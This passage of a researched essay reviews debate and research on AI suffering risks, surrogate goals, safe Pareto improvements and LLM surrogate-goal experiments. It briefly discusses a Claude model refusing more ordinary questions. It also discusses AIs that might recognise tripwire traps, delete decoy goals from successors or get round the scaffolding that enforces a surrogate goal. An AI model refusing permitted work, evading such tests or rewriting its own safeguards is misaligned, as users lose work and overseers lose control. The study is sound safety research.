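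cousin_it replied that people want more than pleasure. Pain alone can ruin a future, but bliss alone may not make one good. Shulman joined the thread to answer this. Extreme pain is easier to cause than extreme pleasure today, he argued, because evolution had to stop animals from triggering their own pleasure at will, whereas no animal looks for ways to maximise its pain. Full control over a nervous system would remove the difference. Shulman also thought that people tend to compare terrible pains with feeble pleasures. cousin_it accepted that such blissful minds were possible but doubted that humanity would want to give them the universe, and worried that a series of changes like these could turn a person into a paperclip maximiser.

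Christiano added that animals prefer to go on living even at the risk of extreme pain. Suffering-focused thinkers tend to dismiss this preference as a product of natural selection, he argued, but the horror of intense suffering has the same origin.

Outside the thread, Knutsson (2017) objected that nobody had said what a unit of pleasure or pain was. The same problem would arise in asking whether a joule of energy could produce more units of fear or of pride. Knutsson also noted that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of designing the hardware, which could be lower for pain. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* goes further, suggesting that there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment, so that the worst suffering has no equally intense opposite. These replies weaken Shulman's case for symmetry but don't establish asymmetry, which leaves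 the choice of w largely to each person's values.

### The peak, the pit and the plain

cousin_it offered a picture of the AIs that people might build. Most of them form a flat plain, where paperclip maximisers and the like kill everyone without fuss. A tall, thin peak stands for AI that has human values. Around the peak lies a pit "that's astronomically deeper", containing AIs that almost have human values and other designs that sound natural to people. Anyone aiming for the peak might fall into the pit, and if that is the likelier result, cousin_it would rather have the plain.

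A commenter called Lumifer thought the opposite of what people want isn't close to what they want. In Lumifer's example, someone who asks for chocolate ice cream and narrowly misses gets strawberry. Another commenter replied that "return val" and "return -val" are one character apart in a program, a slip Yudkowsky also described on Arbital. Lumifer also objected that cousin_it had moved from "losing part of human values could be unacceptable" to "losing any part leads to hell". cousin_it conceded that not every error would lead to hell, and argued instead that even a 1% chance of a hell might outweigh the good futures, a claim that again depends on w.

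David Althaus, who had written about s-risks with Gloor, gave a reason to expect the pit to be wide, meaning that a dystopia is likely: any one of many failures is enough to cause one. Gloor had made a similar point about how much has to go right for a utopia. Wei Dai, known for work on decision theory, replied to an argument from cousin_it that resembled Althaus's. Dai said that a thing can be harder to achieve without being worth less once achieved, and that the extra ingredients of a good life may be complicated and yet use hardly any matter or energy. This reply bears on how deep the pit is rather than how likely.

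Althaus also proposed a test for whether to support work against extinction. Someone who expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering should want humanity to survive if they think 50 units of happiness make up for one of suffering, but should concentrate on s-risks if they think it takes 1,000. Althaus warned that this test ignored cooperation, tractability and moral uncertainty.

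Gloor's position was milder than cousin_it's. He endorsed putting s-risks first only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness. He thought the suffering in the pit would be enormous by present standards, but mostly accidental and far from the worst possible. He also thought anyone persuaded by Shulman's symmetry should probably keep worrying about extinction, because more futures would be optimised for good than for bad. Gloor, who wrote the first full report on fail-safe measures, therefore agreed with Christiano about what a traditional utilitarian should do.

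On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano said that a complete failure of alignment would destroy close to 100% of humanity's potential, but that the outcome was probably not literally as bad as a barren Earth.

The thread contained very little about fail-safe designs. cousin_it suggested that one might prevent the worst hells by solving the problem of consciousness and telling the AI what suffering is, without specifying the rest of human values. Gloor cautioned that forbidding an AI to run any suffering mind might rule out safer designs, and that some suffering early on could be the lesser evil if it helped to get the AI's goals right. Nobody assessed backup goals or dummy goals, so we can't tell from the thread whether alignment researchers thought these would work.

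### Threats and the civilisations that hate suffering

Christiano thought the best direct way to reduce s-risks was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. Surrogate goals would count as such work, though he didn't mention them. But he thought the work could wait, because a civilisation that succeeds at alignment will have time to decide how to respond to threats, while one that fails gets no second chance. He allowed one exception, that failed alignment might commit the future to a particular and probably mistaken decision theory (a rule for how to choose when others are trying to influence the choice). This exception is relevant to fail-safe measures, which are meant for cases where alignment fails.

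Thinking about extortion also led Christiano to the uncomfortable claim that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, since a threat of torture is pointless against someone who doesn't mind torture. In 2012, a commenter on Shulman's post had similarly argued that large quantities of hedonium are most likely where powerful groups care about pleasure, and that rivals could extort those groups by threatening to make dolorium. Another commenter asked whether promises of bliss wouldn't be just as common. Christiano's claim is plausible for optimised suffering, the only kind he counted. It is much less plausible for s-risks in general, since a paperclip maximiser's worker programs could suffer even if nobody in the universe cared about suffering.

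If the claim is true, saving humanity could be bad by suffering-focused standards, because it adds one more civilisation for others to threaten. Christiano first guessed that it wouldn't be bad, because young civilisations probably supply much of the incentive for threats already, while mature ones add little and can use their influence to prevent suffering. But in a later exchange with Dai, he wrote that someone concerned only with suffering would prefer that the average civilisation did not exist, and that it wasn't clear humanity's descendants would be any better.

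Dai argued that people know too little about ethics and decision theory to answer the question yet, so they should keep civilisation going until somebody can answer it properly. He thought a well-designed AI could take its time over the matter and, if necessary, decide that humanity should not become a suffering-hating civilisation. Christiano accepted this argument for anyone with even modest moral uncertainty, but not for someone committed to a suffering-focused view. Gloor objected that an AI might get its prior beliefs or decision theory slightly wrong and never correct the mistake, but admitted to having no idea how likely that was.

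Christiano proposed a compromise in which everyone would spend a little time on s-risks and do the easy things, while suffering-focused people would "do less stuff that tends to lead to the destruction of the world". He also wanted to avoid a situation where only suffering-focused people will work on s-risks, because they would then have a reason to recruit others to their values. Sotala accepted and jokingly promised not to destroy the world, though the underlying fear was real. In another forum discussion, a commenter explained that a strict negative utilitarian who felt sure that a misaligned AI would contain no suffering would give no weight to the reasons against building it.

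### Old news or a new idea

The commenter komponisto was puzzled by cousin_it's excitement, because s-risks had seemed to komponisto to be part of the site's conventional wisdom already. Komponisto added that there had even been a scandal about one kind, apparently referring to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew about it and didn't help to create it. Dai pointed to discussions from 2012 onwards and asked cousin_it, "Didn't you realize this yourself back in 2012?" Another reader traced the idea to a 2011 post by Tomasik.

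Sotala remembered differently. He said the conventional wisdom was that bad AI would probably kill everyone, or produce a future that went against human values even if it made people happy. People had responded to the scandal by never discussing it again or by complaining about how the site had handled it. He had never seen anyone conclude that s-risks deserved their own investigation and dedicated work. komponisto partly agreed, writing that the need for separate strategies might rest on assumptions that the community had not made.

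The two memories are compatible, because many of these people knew that AI could produce something worse than extinction, but few had done anything different as a result. cousin_it described correctly thinking that s-risks were much less likely than extinction, but wrongly concluding from this that they weren't worth worrying about. Another commenter blamed the writing in earlier articles, which used words like "computronium" and discussed two-envelope problems, and probably wouldn't have finished them. Gloor agreed that FRI's articles, including the 2016 report on fail-safe measures, had failed to get the point across.

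These exchanges suggest that alignment researchers were aware of the problem but, as the charge of neglect holds, did little practical work on it. At least one had a considered reason. Dai had always thought that building a good AI was the way to prevent astronomical suffering anywhere, so the two causes needed much the same research. But he also wondered whether the community was now large enough for some people to specialise.

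The record is limited, however. A few people wrote many of the 106 comments, often under pseudonyms. Christiano's opinion matters because he was an important alignment researcher who had evidently thought about the subject, but no one surveyed his colleagues.

### The 2019 agenda and Gloor's appeal

In 2019 Jesse Clifton posted a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems, written for the Effective Altruism Foundation's s-risk researchers. A sympathetic reader had trouble with the definition of an s-risk, and asked whether a future in which humanity settles thousands of planets, each with as much suffering as Earth has now, would be an s-risk or an acceptable outcome. The reader also couldn't tell from the agenda's headings whether a concern with s-risks led to different technical goals. They worried, too, that an explicit ethical view might exclude people from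 a coalition, such as an AI developer who wanted to take factory farming into space.

Clifton answered that the concern changed priorities within AI safety and made some dangers, including near misses, more salient. But he had deliberately chosen topics that other safety researchers would value too. The exchange was friendly and led the foundation to change its definition to the present one. The change made neglect harder to measure, because an alignment researcher could now take up the agenda without caring about s-risks.

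Gloor later addressed alignment researchers directly in *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage*. Gloor began by acknowledging that suffering-focused people had taken up s-risks because of how bad they could be, not because they seemed likely or easy to prevent. There was no reason to expect these people to be especially good at the work. The promising interventions required an understanding of how advanced AI systems are built and trained, and Gloor thought alignment researchers understood this better.

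Most of Gloor's suggestions concerned the character of future AI systems. Developers could follow Yudkowsky's principle of hyperexistential separation, keep early systems from modelling distant superintelligences, and avoid instilling anything like human malevolence during training. They could also be wary of powerful AIs that don't share human values and have little to lose. Gloor granted that it might be too early to do much, but asked researchers to at least watch for when the work became feasible.

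He also rejected the idea that alignment already covers the problem. He argued that partial success could still produce near misses, but that AI companies would try to align their systems whether or not altruists helped, so the effect of one more alignment researcher was hard to predict. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise holds that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the broader concern that even safety work aimed at s-risks makes extinction less likely, and some s-risks can happen only if humanity survives. Gloor answered that the community should plan its work as a whole, with a mixture of projects that improves alignment and lowers s-risks overall.

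### The 2023 question about "AI hell"

In 2023 Dawn Drescher asked the readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum why so few of them were working to prevent AI hell. Drescher considered s-risks more important, more neglected and more tractable than alignment and, like Gloor, thought it easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to hit one narrow target. Drescher would accept a second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million.

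Drescher's probabilities were not wildly different from Christiano's. Drescher guessed that s-risks were 1–10% as likely as a world with several competing superintelligences, which Drescher thought about 90% likely. But Drescher's weight of 300 million on s-risks is 300,000 times the break-even weight implied by Christiano's figures. Another reader thought s-risks only a bit worse than death and perhaps twice as bad as human extinction. By Christiano's figures, that weight makes work against extinction 500 times more valuable than work against s-risks. If these people are typical, s-risk advocates would gain more from arguing about values than from improving their forecasts.

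Other answers questioned how astronomical suffering would come about. One reader pointed out that hardly anyone would be aiming for it, whereas plenty of people are aiming for a good future. Another observed that nobody can blackmail a paperclip maximiser by threatening to simulate torture, so a war between misaligned AIs needn't involve much suffering. Drescher replied that the danger came from AIs that were nearly aligned, and that even GPT-4 sounded "pretty aligned to me, maybe dangerously so". This reply returns to both the pit and Christiano's point about threats.

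Drescher's case for tractability was less well received. Drescher had argued that any reasonably rational AI would adopt a good method of avoiding conflict, because no one wants to lose the gains from trade. A reader asked why the AIs wouldn't then find the method themselves. Another participant, who considered AI conflict a top priority, agreed that Drescher's was the wrong argument for working on it. This participant's preferred reason was that some rational AIs would not avoid conflict by default, and people might be able to steer development towards those that would. Drescher added that AIs might know several good ways to bargain and fail to agree on which to use.

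Some of the reasons were personal or practical and unrelated to the arguments. One person avoided the subject because of pain-related psychological trauma, and suspected that other researchers did the same. Others saw no route into the work without a technical degree and a place at one of a few very selective organisations. A 16-year-old tried reading the main authors and found them too theoretical. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a later post, also mentions motivation, and adds that even people who fully accept the goal are often unsure what pursuing it would involve.

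The thread doesn't show how common any of these reasons were, and Drescher had suggested several of the answers before inviting readers to vote.

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a post written during Donald Trump's second term, concedes that s-risks are less likely than extinction but recommends talking about them anyway, because powerful people have grown used to warnings of death and might still fear endless pain, as medieval nobles feared damnation. Sceptical readers questioned whether warnings had failed because death didn't sound bad enough. They also thought s-risks were more speculative than extinction, and that comparisons with hell would make the whole subject sound like religion. The author answered that the audience included the Trump administration, where a link with religion might help. The post also proposes a rule for engineers that AI systems should be physically unable to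 use pain or fear to control people. The replies concentrated on persuasion and on bargaining with future AIs, and nobody discussed how to build such a system.

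## Tests of workability: the authors' revisions, theorems and experiments

Gloor himself made the bluntest public criticism of the fail-safe proposals. In a comment under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he wrote that most of the ideas in his 2016 report now seemed "inapplicable" and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He disliked many of the ideas on Baumann's later list for similar reasons.

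Gloor did not discuss the proposals individually. Part of the problem is probably that several assume an AI with an explicit utility function that its designers can edit, but a neural network trained on human judgements has no obvious place for them to add a backup goal.

He still supported the aim, but now wanted research on bargaining, on threats and the decision theory behind them, and on surrogate goals. He also thought much work remained to sort out which parts of alignment research matter for s-risks, and invited people who understood alignment well to get in touch.

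An alignment researcher who read the 2016 report and put it aside reached much the same conclusion as its author later did, so a lack of interest in the report's proposals is poor evidence that researchers overlooked something good.

### Whether alignment research already covers the problem

Gloor was replying to a commenter who doubted that worst-case AI safety needed to be a separate subject. Baumann had written that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work also turned out to be the most effective way to reduce s-risks. The commenter parodied this by saying that, by the same reasoning, it would be a striking coincidence if the algorithms that find web pages about using Comic Sans when alone also found pages about hiring two private investigators to follow each other. Google uses the same algorithms for both queries, and a routine that sorts numbers will also sort words. If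 alignment methods are equally general, a method for making an AI pursue human values will also make it avoid causing suffering.

Gloor conceded that the coincidence wasn't obviously striking. He agreed that if most of the harm came from misaligned AI, people worried about s-risks should work on alignment's top priorities. But he still thought it very unlikely that the two sets of priorities would overlap completely, because he worried about alignment that partly works.

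Baumann accepted that alignment is general-purpose. He wrote that if somebody aligned an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, alignment and worst-case safety would be the same thing, with some caveats. But in practice, he wrote, people will align AI with "human values" or an economic goal. He admitted that one could then say the remaining problem is no longer technical.

That is a large admission, since it turns part of the case for a new technical field into a case for persuading developers. The comparison with Google is also flawed because it assumes the method works, while fail-safe measures are for methods that don't. Two methods that are equally good when they succeed may fail in very different ways. Extortion is another gap, because even a perfectly aligned AI can face threats.

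### Proposals that never became testable

Most of the fail-safe ideas stayed too vague for anyone to show whether they worked. Oesterheld's backup utility function depends on a condition that detects failure, but Baumann's summary doesn't specify that condition. The dummy goal reappeared on Baumann's list as a "benign test environment", but *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* doesn't name a suitable goal. It only says that the environment must be harmless yet complex enough to test an advanced AI, and suggests avoiding tests that require the AI to model other minds.

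Besides lacking a definition of suffering, a finite penalty for causing it can be outweighed by any goal whose rewards have no limit. If an AI gets one point per paperclip, for example, it still gains by accepting a million-point penalty to make two million paperclips. Baumann suggested capping the other goals or giving suffering a fixed share of the votes in a kind of internal parliament.

Tripwires came closest to being testable. Baumann described baits that would give an AI an apparent chance either to gain a lot by creating vast suffering or to gain power, such as internet access, through extortion. A developer could stage either one and see whether a model takes it. But Baumann called the approach "rather flaky", since a superintelligent AI might recognise any trap humans design, and he knew of no rigorous definition that separates extortion from ordinary trade.

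### A threat with and without a surrogate goal

Surrogate goals fared better, largely because they are simple enough to model as a game. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob, who demands money and threatens to kill her. Alice changes her goals so that she also hates the idea of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm, as much as she hates the idea of her own death. Threatening to make the sphere then works as well for Bob as threatening to kill her.

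Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bob demands 30 units and Alice would lose 100 if she died. She refuses 10% of the time, and Bob then carries out his threat and loses 20, whichever threat he made.

| | Bob threatens Alice's life | Bob threatens to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice expects to pay | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 27 |
| Real loss expected from executed threats | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0 |
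| Total real loss expected | 37 | 27 |
| Bob's expected gain | 27 − 0.1 × 20 = 25 | 25 |

Bob does equally well in both columns, so he has no reason to resist the change. Alice still expects to lose 27 units to extortion. Baumann was clear that a surrogate goal doesn't prevent this loss and only removes the harm from threats that are carried out.

Alice sometimes refuses, even though she loses 100 by refusing and only 30 by paying, because refusals discourage threats. If she pays with probability p, Bob expects to gain 30p − 20(1 − p) from a threat, which is positive only when p is above 0.4. If Bob is rational and knows that she pays less often than that, he won't threaten her.

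For the surrogate goal to work, Alice has to give in to sphere threats as often as she gave in to death threats. If she remembers that spheres are harmless and gives in only half the time, Bob expects 15 − 10 = 5 units and goes back to threatening her life. If she always gives in, Bob expects 30, and extorting her becomes more attractive than before. Baumann called the ideal "threatener-neutral". A change that leaves threateners worse off might also provoke punishment, which they would aim at Alice's original goals because she still cares about those while deciding whether to change.

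With exact neutrality Bob has no preference between the two threats, so Alice must make a tiny concession to get him to threaten the sphere. The concession has to be bigger if Bob knows something she doesn't. Suppose making the sphere would secretly cost him 50 instead of 20. A sphere threat is then worth only 27 − 5 = 22 to him, so he threatens her life. To make him prefer the sphere threat, Alice would have to pay up in at least 93.75% of sphere threats, and she would be offering the same generous terms to every other extortionist. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a trade-off between deflecting more threats and bargaining from a weaker position. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much carrying out each threat would harm them, for instance in reputation. A companion model, in *Surrogate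 goals under uncertainty* (2019), covers the case in which both sides are unsure but know how unsure the other is.

Bob must also believe that Alice's goals have changed. If he thinks the change is a ruse, he will threaten her life, leaving her no better or worse off than before. Convincing him is difficult because people infer what others value from what they do. Alice takes care every day not to die, whereas an ideal surrogate goal never affects her behaviour until someone threatens her. She could spend money campaigning against platinum spheres to prove her sincerity, but that would interfere with her real goals. Once she has changed, she also has a reason to keep quiet, because telling people about the spheres invites threats. Baumann hoped that AI systems could convince threateners more easily. Developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start and make the system's goals transparent,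 or a threatener could run a faithful simulation of the system.

Choosing a surrogate goal raises other difficulties. "Preventing murder" would be useless as a surrogate because a single death threat would target both it and the original goal. An object that can vary in size is better than a fixed one, because a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to create a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. The most elegant version stays inactive until someone makes a threat, but it needs a reliable way to detect threats.

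Surrogate goals are also harder to use in families and other groups. If each of Alice's relatives picks a different surrogate, a threat involving her sphere frightens only Alice, while a death threat still frightens all of them, so Bob may prefer the death threat. Baumann proposed a shared scheme that would assign similar surrogates to people with similar goals, but he saw no clear way to get everyone to adopt it.

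Prominent alignment researchers noticed this work. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) awarded Baumann's post $2,000 as one of six winners from more than 40 entries. They called adding fail-safes to an AI's utility function "a promising idea" and were glad to see it treated in more detail. Baumann also thanks Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, who both worked on alignment outside FRI, for comments on a draft. The prize counts against the claim that the field ignored everything FRI produced, but it is weaker evidence about workability because the judges explained their choice in a single sentence.

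### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, generalised the idea into a set of theorems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Oesterheld had begun the work at FRI and continued it with Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University. They presented a short version at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2021.

Their main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to be a better strategist. Each commission can demand the desert or give way, with or without an army. A country is better off armed whatever the other one does, so by default both commissions raise armies. If both also demand the desert, there is a war. The parliaments can't estimate how likely war is.

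They can still improve matters by giving both commissions a new public and binding instruction. Neither may raise an army, but each must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each pair in the table lists Aliceland's real payoff first and Bobbesia's second. The −5 for war is illustrative.

| What the commissions decide | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instruction |
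|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions act as though an unarmed clash were worth −5 to each side, so they have no reason to be bolder or more timid than before. Neither country ends up worse off than it would have been otherwise, and both are better off if they would have gone to war. This holds even if nobody knows the probability of war. The unarmed clash has the same function as Alice's sphere.

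In general, let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play a game G, and let uᵢ be the real utility of player i. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty.

To establish that certainty, Oesterheld and Conitzer made two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and that deleting such actions from the game doesn't change how they play. The second is that, once those actions are deleted, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The assumptions are consistent with each other, because representatives would satisfy both if they reduced every game to its essentials and then looked up their move in a book with one page for each kind of game.

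The assumption about names is easier to doubt. People often settle on an option because its label stands out, and a commission might demand the desert more boldly if it knows nobody will die, even when the clash counts as a war under its contract. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledged the point about labels and replied that the description of the game should include any context that matters, in which case the assumption might no longer apply.

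Aliceland could agree to the new instruction and then send an army. To prevent this, each country can make its instruction conditional: if the other side's instruction is identical to this one, play the modified game, and otherwise demand the desert with an army. Neither country then gains by deviating. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every safe Pareto improvement can result from such an equilibrium, provided that the default gives each player at least what it could secure against opponents who were trying to hurt it. This removes the incentive to opt out only if each side can read the other's instructions and trust them to be binding.

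In some games only one side has to commit. Oesterheld and Conitzer described two robots that share a resource. The first is tempted to steal, and the second wastes effort guarding against theft. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and adjust its payoffs so that the robots' other disagreement, over which project to work on, turns out as it would have anyway. Surrogate goals are also meant to work this way, without a commitment from Bob.

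Deciding whether a given game has a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is NP-complete even with two players, so no known algorithm can be relied on to do it quickly for large games. The problem becomes easy if the players can invent new moves and coordinate on what those moves lead to. The safety requirement also rules out some deals that both players would prefer. In one game, the default may give one player 4 and the other nothing, with each equally likely to receive the 4. Both would prefer a guaranteed 3, but that isn't a safe improvement because the player who would have received 4 would be worse off.

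There may also be several safe improvements to choose from. If the countries could agree that a certain kind of clash gives the desert peacefully to Aliceland, Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia the original, and they would have to bargain again over which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer advised accepting whichever improvement the other side insists on, because in games like this one all the best candidates avoid the war.

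Later work applies the method to other settings. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider someone who chooses which game a group of agents will play but can't predict which equilibrium they will reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They found efficient algorithms for some cases and proved that others are computationally hard. This work is directly relevant to credibility, because checking whether someone kept a promise should often be easier than reading their program in advance.

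### Agents that choose their own programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players had no estimate of how likely war was. A player with definite expectations might turn down a safe improvement because it hoped to win by bargaining hard. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examined such players in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. All three worked at CLR, formerly FRI.

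In their setting, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both players get nothing. This can happen because each player may expect the other to give in, and so submit a program that always insists on that player's favourite slot.

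A renegotiation program adds a step in which it works out what both default programs would do and, if the result is wasteful, checks whether the other program would also renegotiate. If both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each runs its default. In the example, the assistants could agree in advance to replace every mismatch with slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player expects to do at least as well if its program can renegotiate as if it can't. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Under that assumption, renegotiation matters only when both sides have found an outcome that is no worse for either of them. The result is stronger than showing that renegotiation is one possible equilibrium, because it holds whatever else the players believe about each other.

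A second theorem covers how players choose between improvements. Each program now specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, which may depend on the other player's program, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from those that both accept. Under further assumptions, every player gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, the worst efficient outcome for either player pays 1, so both are guaranteed at least 1 instead of risking 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that no better guarantee is possible in general, since players may hold beliefs that make them refuse anything more.

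This theorem needs another, questionable assumption about punishment. Players must be certain that if they add these modest fallback outcomes to their set, the other side won't respond by narrowing its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that the other side has no motive to do so, because the additions never give it something better at the first player's expense. But if the second player knows that failure will now lead to slot 3 and a payoff of 1, instead of no meeting and a payoff of 0, it has less to fear from holding out for slot 2.

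The whole framework is idealised, as DiGiovanni and colleagues said, because it assumes that players can read each other's code perfectly and know each other's payoffs. Real AI systems might become able to commit themselves before they can check each other's commitments. CLR's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can see what the other has done. The successors would then be bound to fight. Better commitment technology therefore helps only if AIs make cooperative commitments first.

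### Yudkowsky's deletion problem again

None of these theorems resolves Yudkowsky's objection that an AI would delete a decoy from its successor's goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that instructions are binding and that representatives can't delegate further, which excludes the problem.

The motive to delete a decoy is weaker in the threat game than it was for the patch W. Suppose Alice minds the sphere and her own death equally, at 100 each. If she stops caring about spheres, Bob returns to threatening her life, so she expects to lose 37 units with or without the surrogate goal. But she can gain by switching her hatred from the sphere to, say, a cube. Bob then threatens her with cubes, which are harmless by the values she held before the switch, so by those values her expected loss falls to 27. Baumann noticed that a modified agent might want to modify itself again in this way. A single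 replacement wouldn't harm Alice's original goals, but an agent that keeps replacing its surrogate goal will have trouble convincing anyone that it holds the latest one.

Protecting against a reversed sign is harder, because the motive to delete the decoy remains. Baumann mentioned an alternative by Armstrong that has no decoy. The designers choose two excellent outcomes, score one of them 1 and the other −1, and score everything else 0. An AI should then produce something excellent whether it maximises or minimises this function. But somebody has to describe an excellent outcome, and an error in that description could lead to a near miss.

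Baumann's main remedy was to make the AI care about keeping its modified goals. He wasn't sure how to do this, and he warned in a footnote that simply forbidding all changes might rule out some good ones. He thought the problem might not arise for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best overall policy in advance and sticking to it. Such an agent would take sphere threats seriously without needing to hate spheres, because a reputation for doing so protects what it really values. But once Bob has made his threat, the agent could refuse, lose nothing it cares about and save 30 units, so this solution works only if the agent really does stick to its policy.

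### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) reported what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals, ten years after Oesterheld first had the idea. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat of real harm.

In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner called David to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. In a pointless version, it threatens to do something irrelevant, such as spend the money on pineapple pizzas. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios like this, and the researchers filtered and corrected them. They asked each model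 for 20 answers per scenario and counted how often it gave in.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to achieve. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the models behaved in more varied ways and mostly ignored pointless threats. The researchers had therefore partly created the behaviour that the surrogate goal had to match.

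They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training in the rewriting step.
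- Fine-tuning, or further training, taught GPT-3.5 to give the same answers to surrogate threats as to ordinary ones. In the main tests it trained on 69 scenarios and faced 32 new ones.

The main measure was the squared difference between how often a model gave in to ordinary threats before the change and to surrogate threats after it. If those rates were 60% and 57%, the squared difference would be 0.0009. Fine-tuning matched the two rates most closely, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. This ranking held across models. But GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

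To check for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An ideal surrogate goal would leave the AI's behavior in these scenarios unchanged.

| Method | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
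| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

The single prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure changed scores very little or not at all. Oesterheld and colleagues preferred the three-step procedure overall.

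The method succeeds partly by design, because the model that makes the final decision sees only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps are perfect, the match is guaranteed, so the results mainly show that models can recognise surrogate threats and translate them. The separate conversations are still useful because they keep the deciding model from knowing that the threat is harmless, which might make it less inclined to give in. They also put the surrogate goal in the software around the model instead of in the model's own goals, so the model has nothing to delete. An outsider may also find a short program easier to inspect than a neural network. But a capable agent that could edit that software, or work out what it was doing, might get round it.

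The experiments support only the condition that an agent should concede as often as before. No second AI chose between an ordinary threat and a surrogate one, so the experiments don't show that threats would be deflected or that a threatener would believe the agent. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and the models were several generations old by the time the paper appeared. Most of the evidence comes from the idea's supporters. Oesterheld and Clifton had both worked for FRI or its successor, and CLR paid for part of the study.

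The scenarios were simple in another way, because the models could only give in or refuse. A business threatened with hostile advertising could also plan a friendly campaign to limit the damage. Oesterheld and colleagues pointed out that it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

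## Grants, staff numbers and surveys

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy gave the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1,000,000 for two years of research and general operations. It explained the grant in two paragraphs, published as *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations*. Open Philanthropy shared EAF's aim of preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". It had therefore "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work until then, though it was wholly positive about some projects, which it didn't name.

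A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and similar grantees to emphasise objectives that people with different values share. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective-altruism community, not AI safety research. Nick Beckstead, one of the grant's two investigators, also worked with EAF on guidelines for discussing the long-term future. Knutsson later criticised these guidelines. In its review of 2019, EAF said it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and mentioned this grant as an example.

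Open Philanthropy gave reasons for the grant that concerned how people talk about suffering. It didn't discuss backup goals, dummy goals or surrogate goals. The grant therefore shows that the largest funder in the field knew about EAF and was willing to support it, but not what the funder thought of the technical proposals.

### The comparison with MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more over the same period. These are its published grants for MIRI's general support, with the EAF grant for comparison.

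| Date | Recipient | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | AI risk |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | AI risk |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years | AI risk |
| July 2019 | EAF | $1,000,000 over two years | Community capacity building |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | AI risk |

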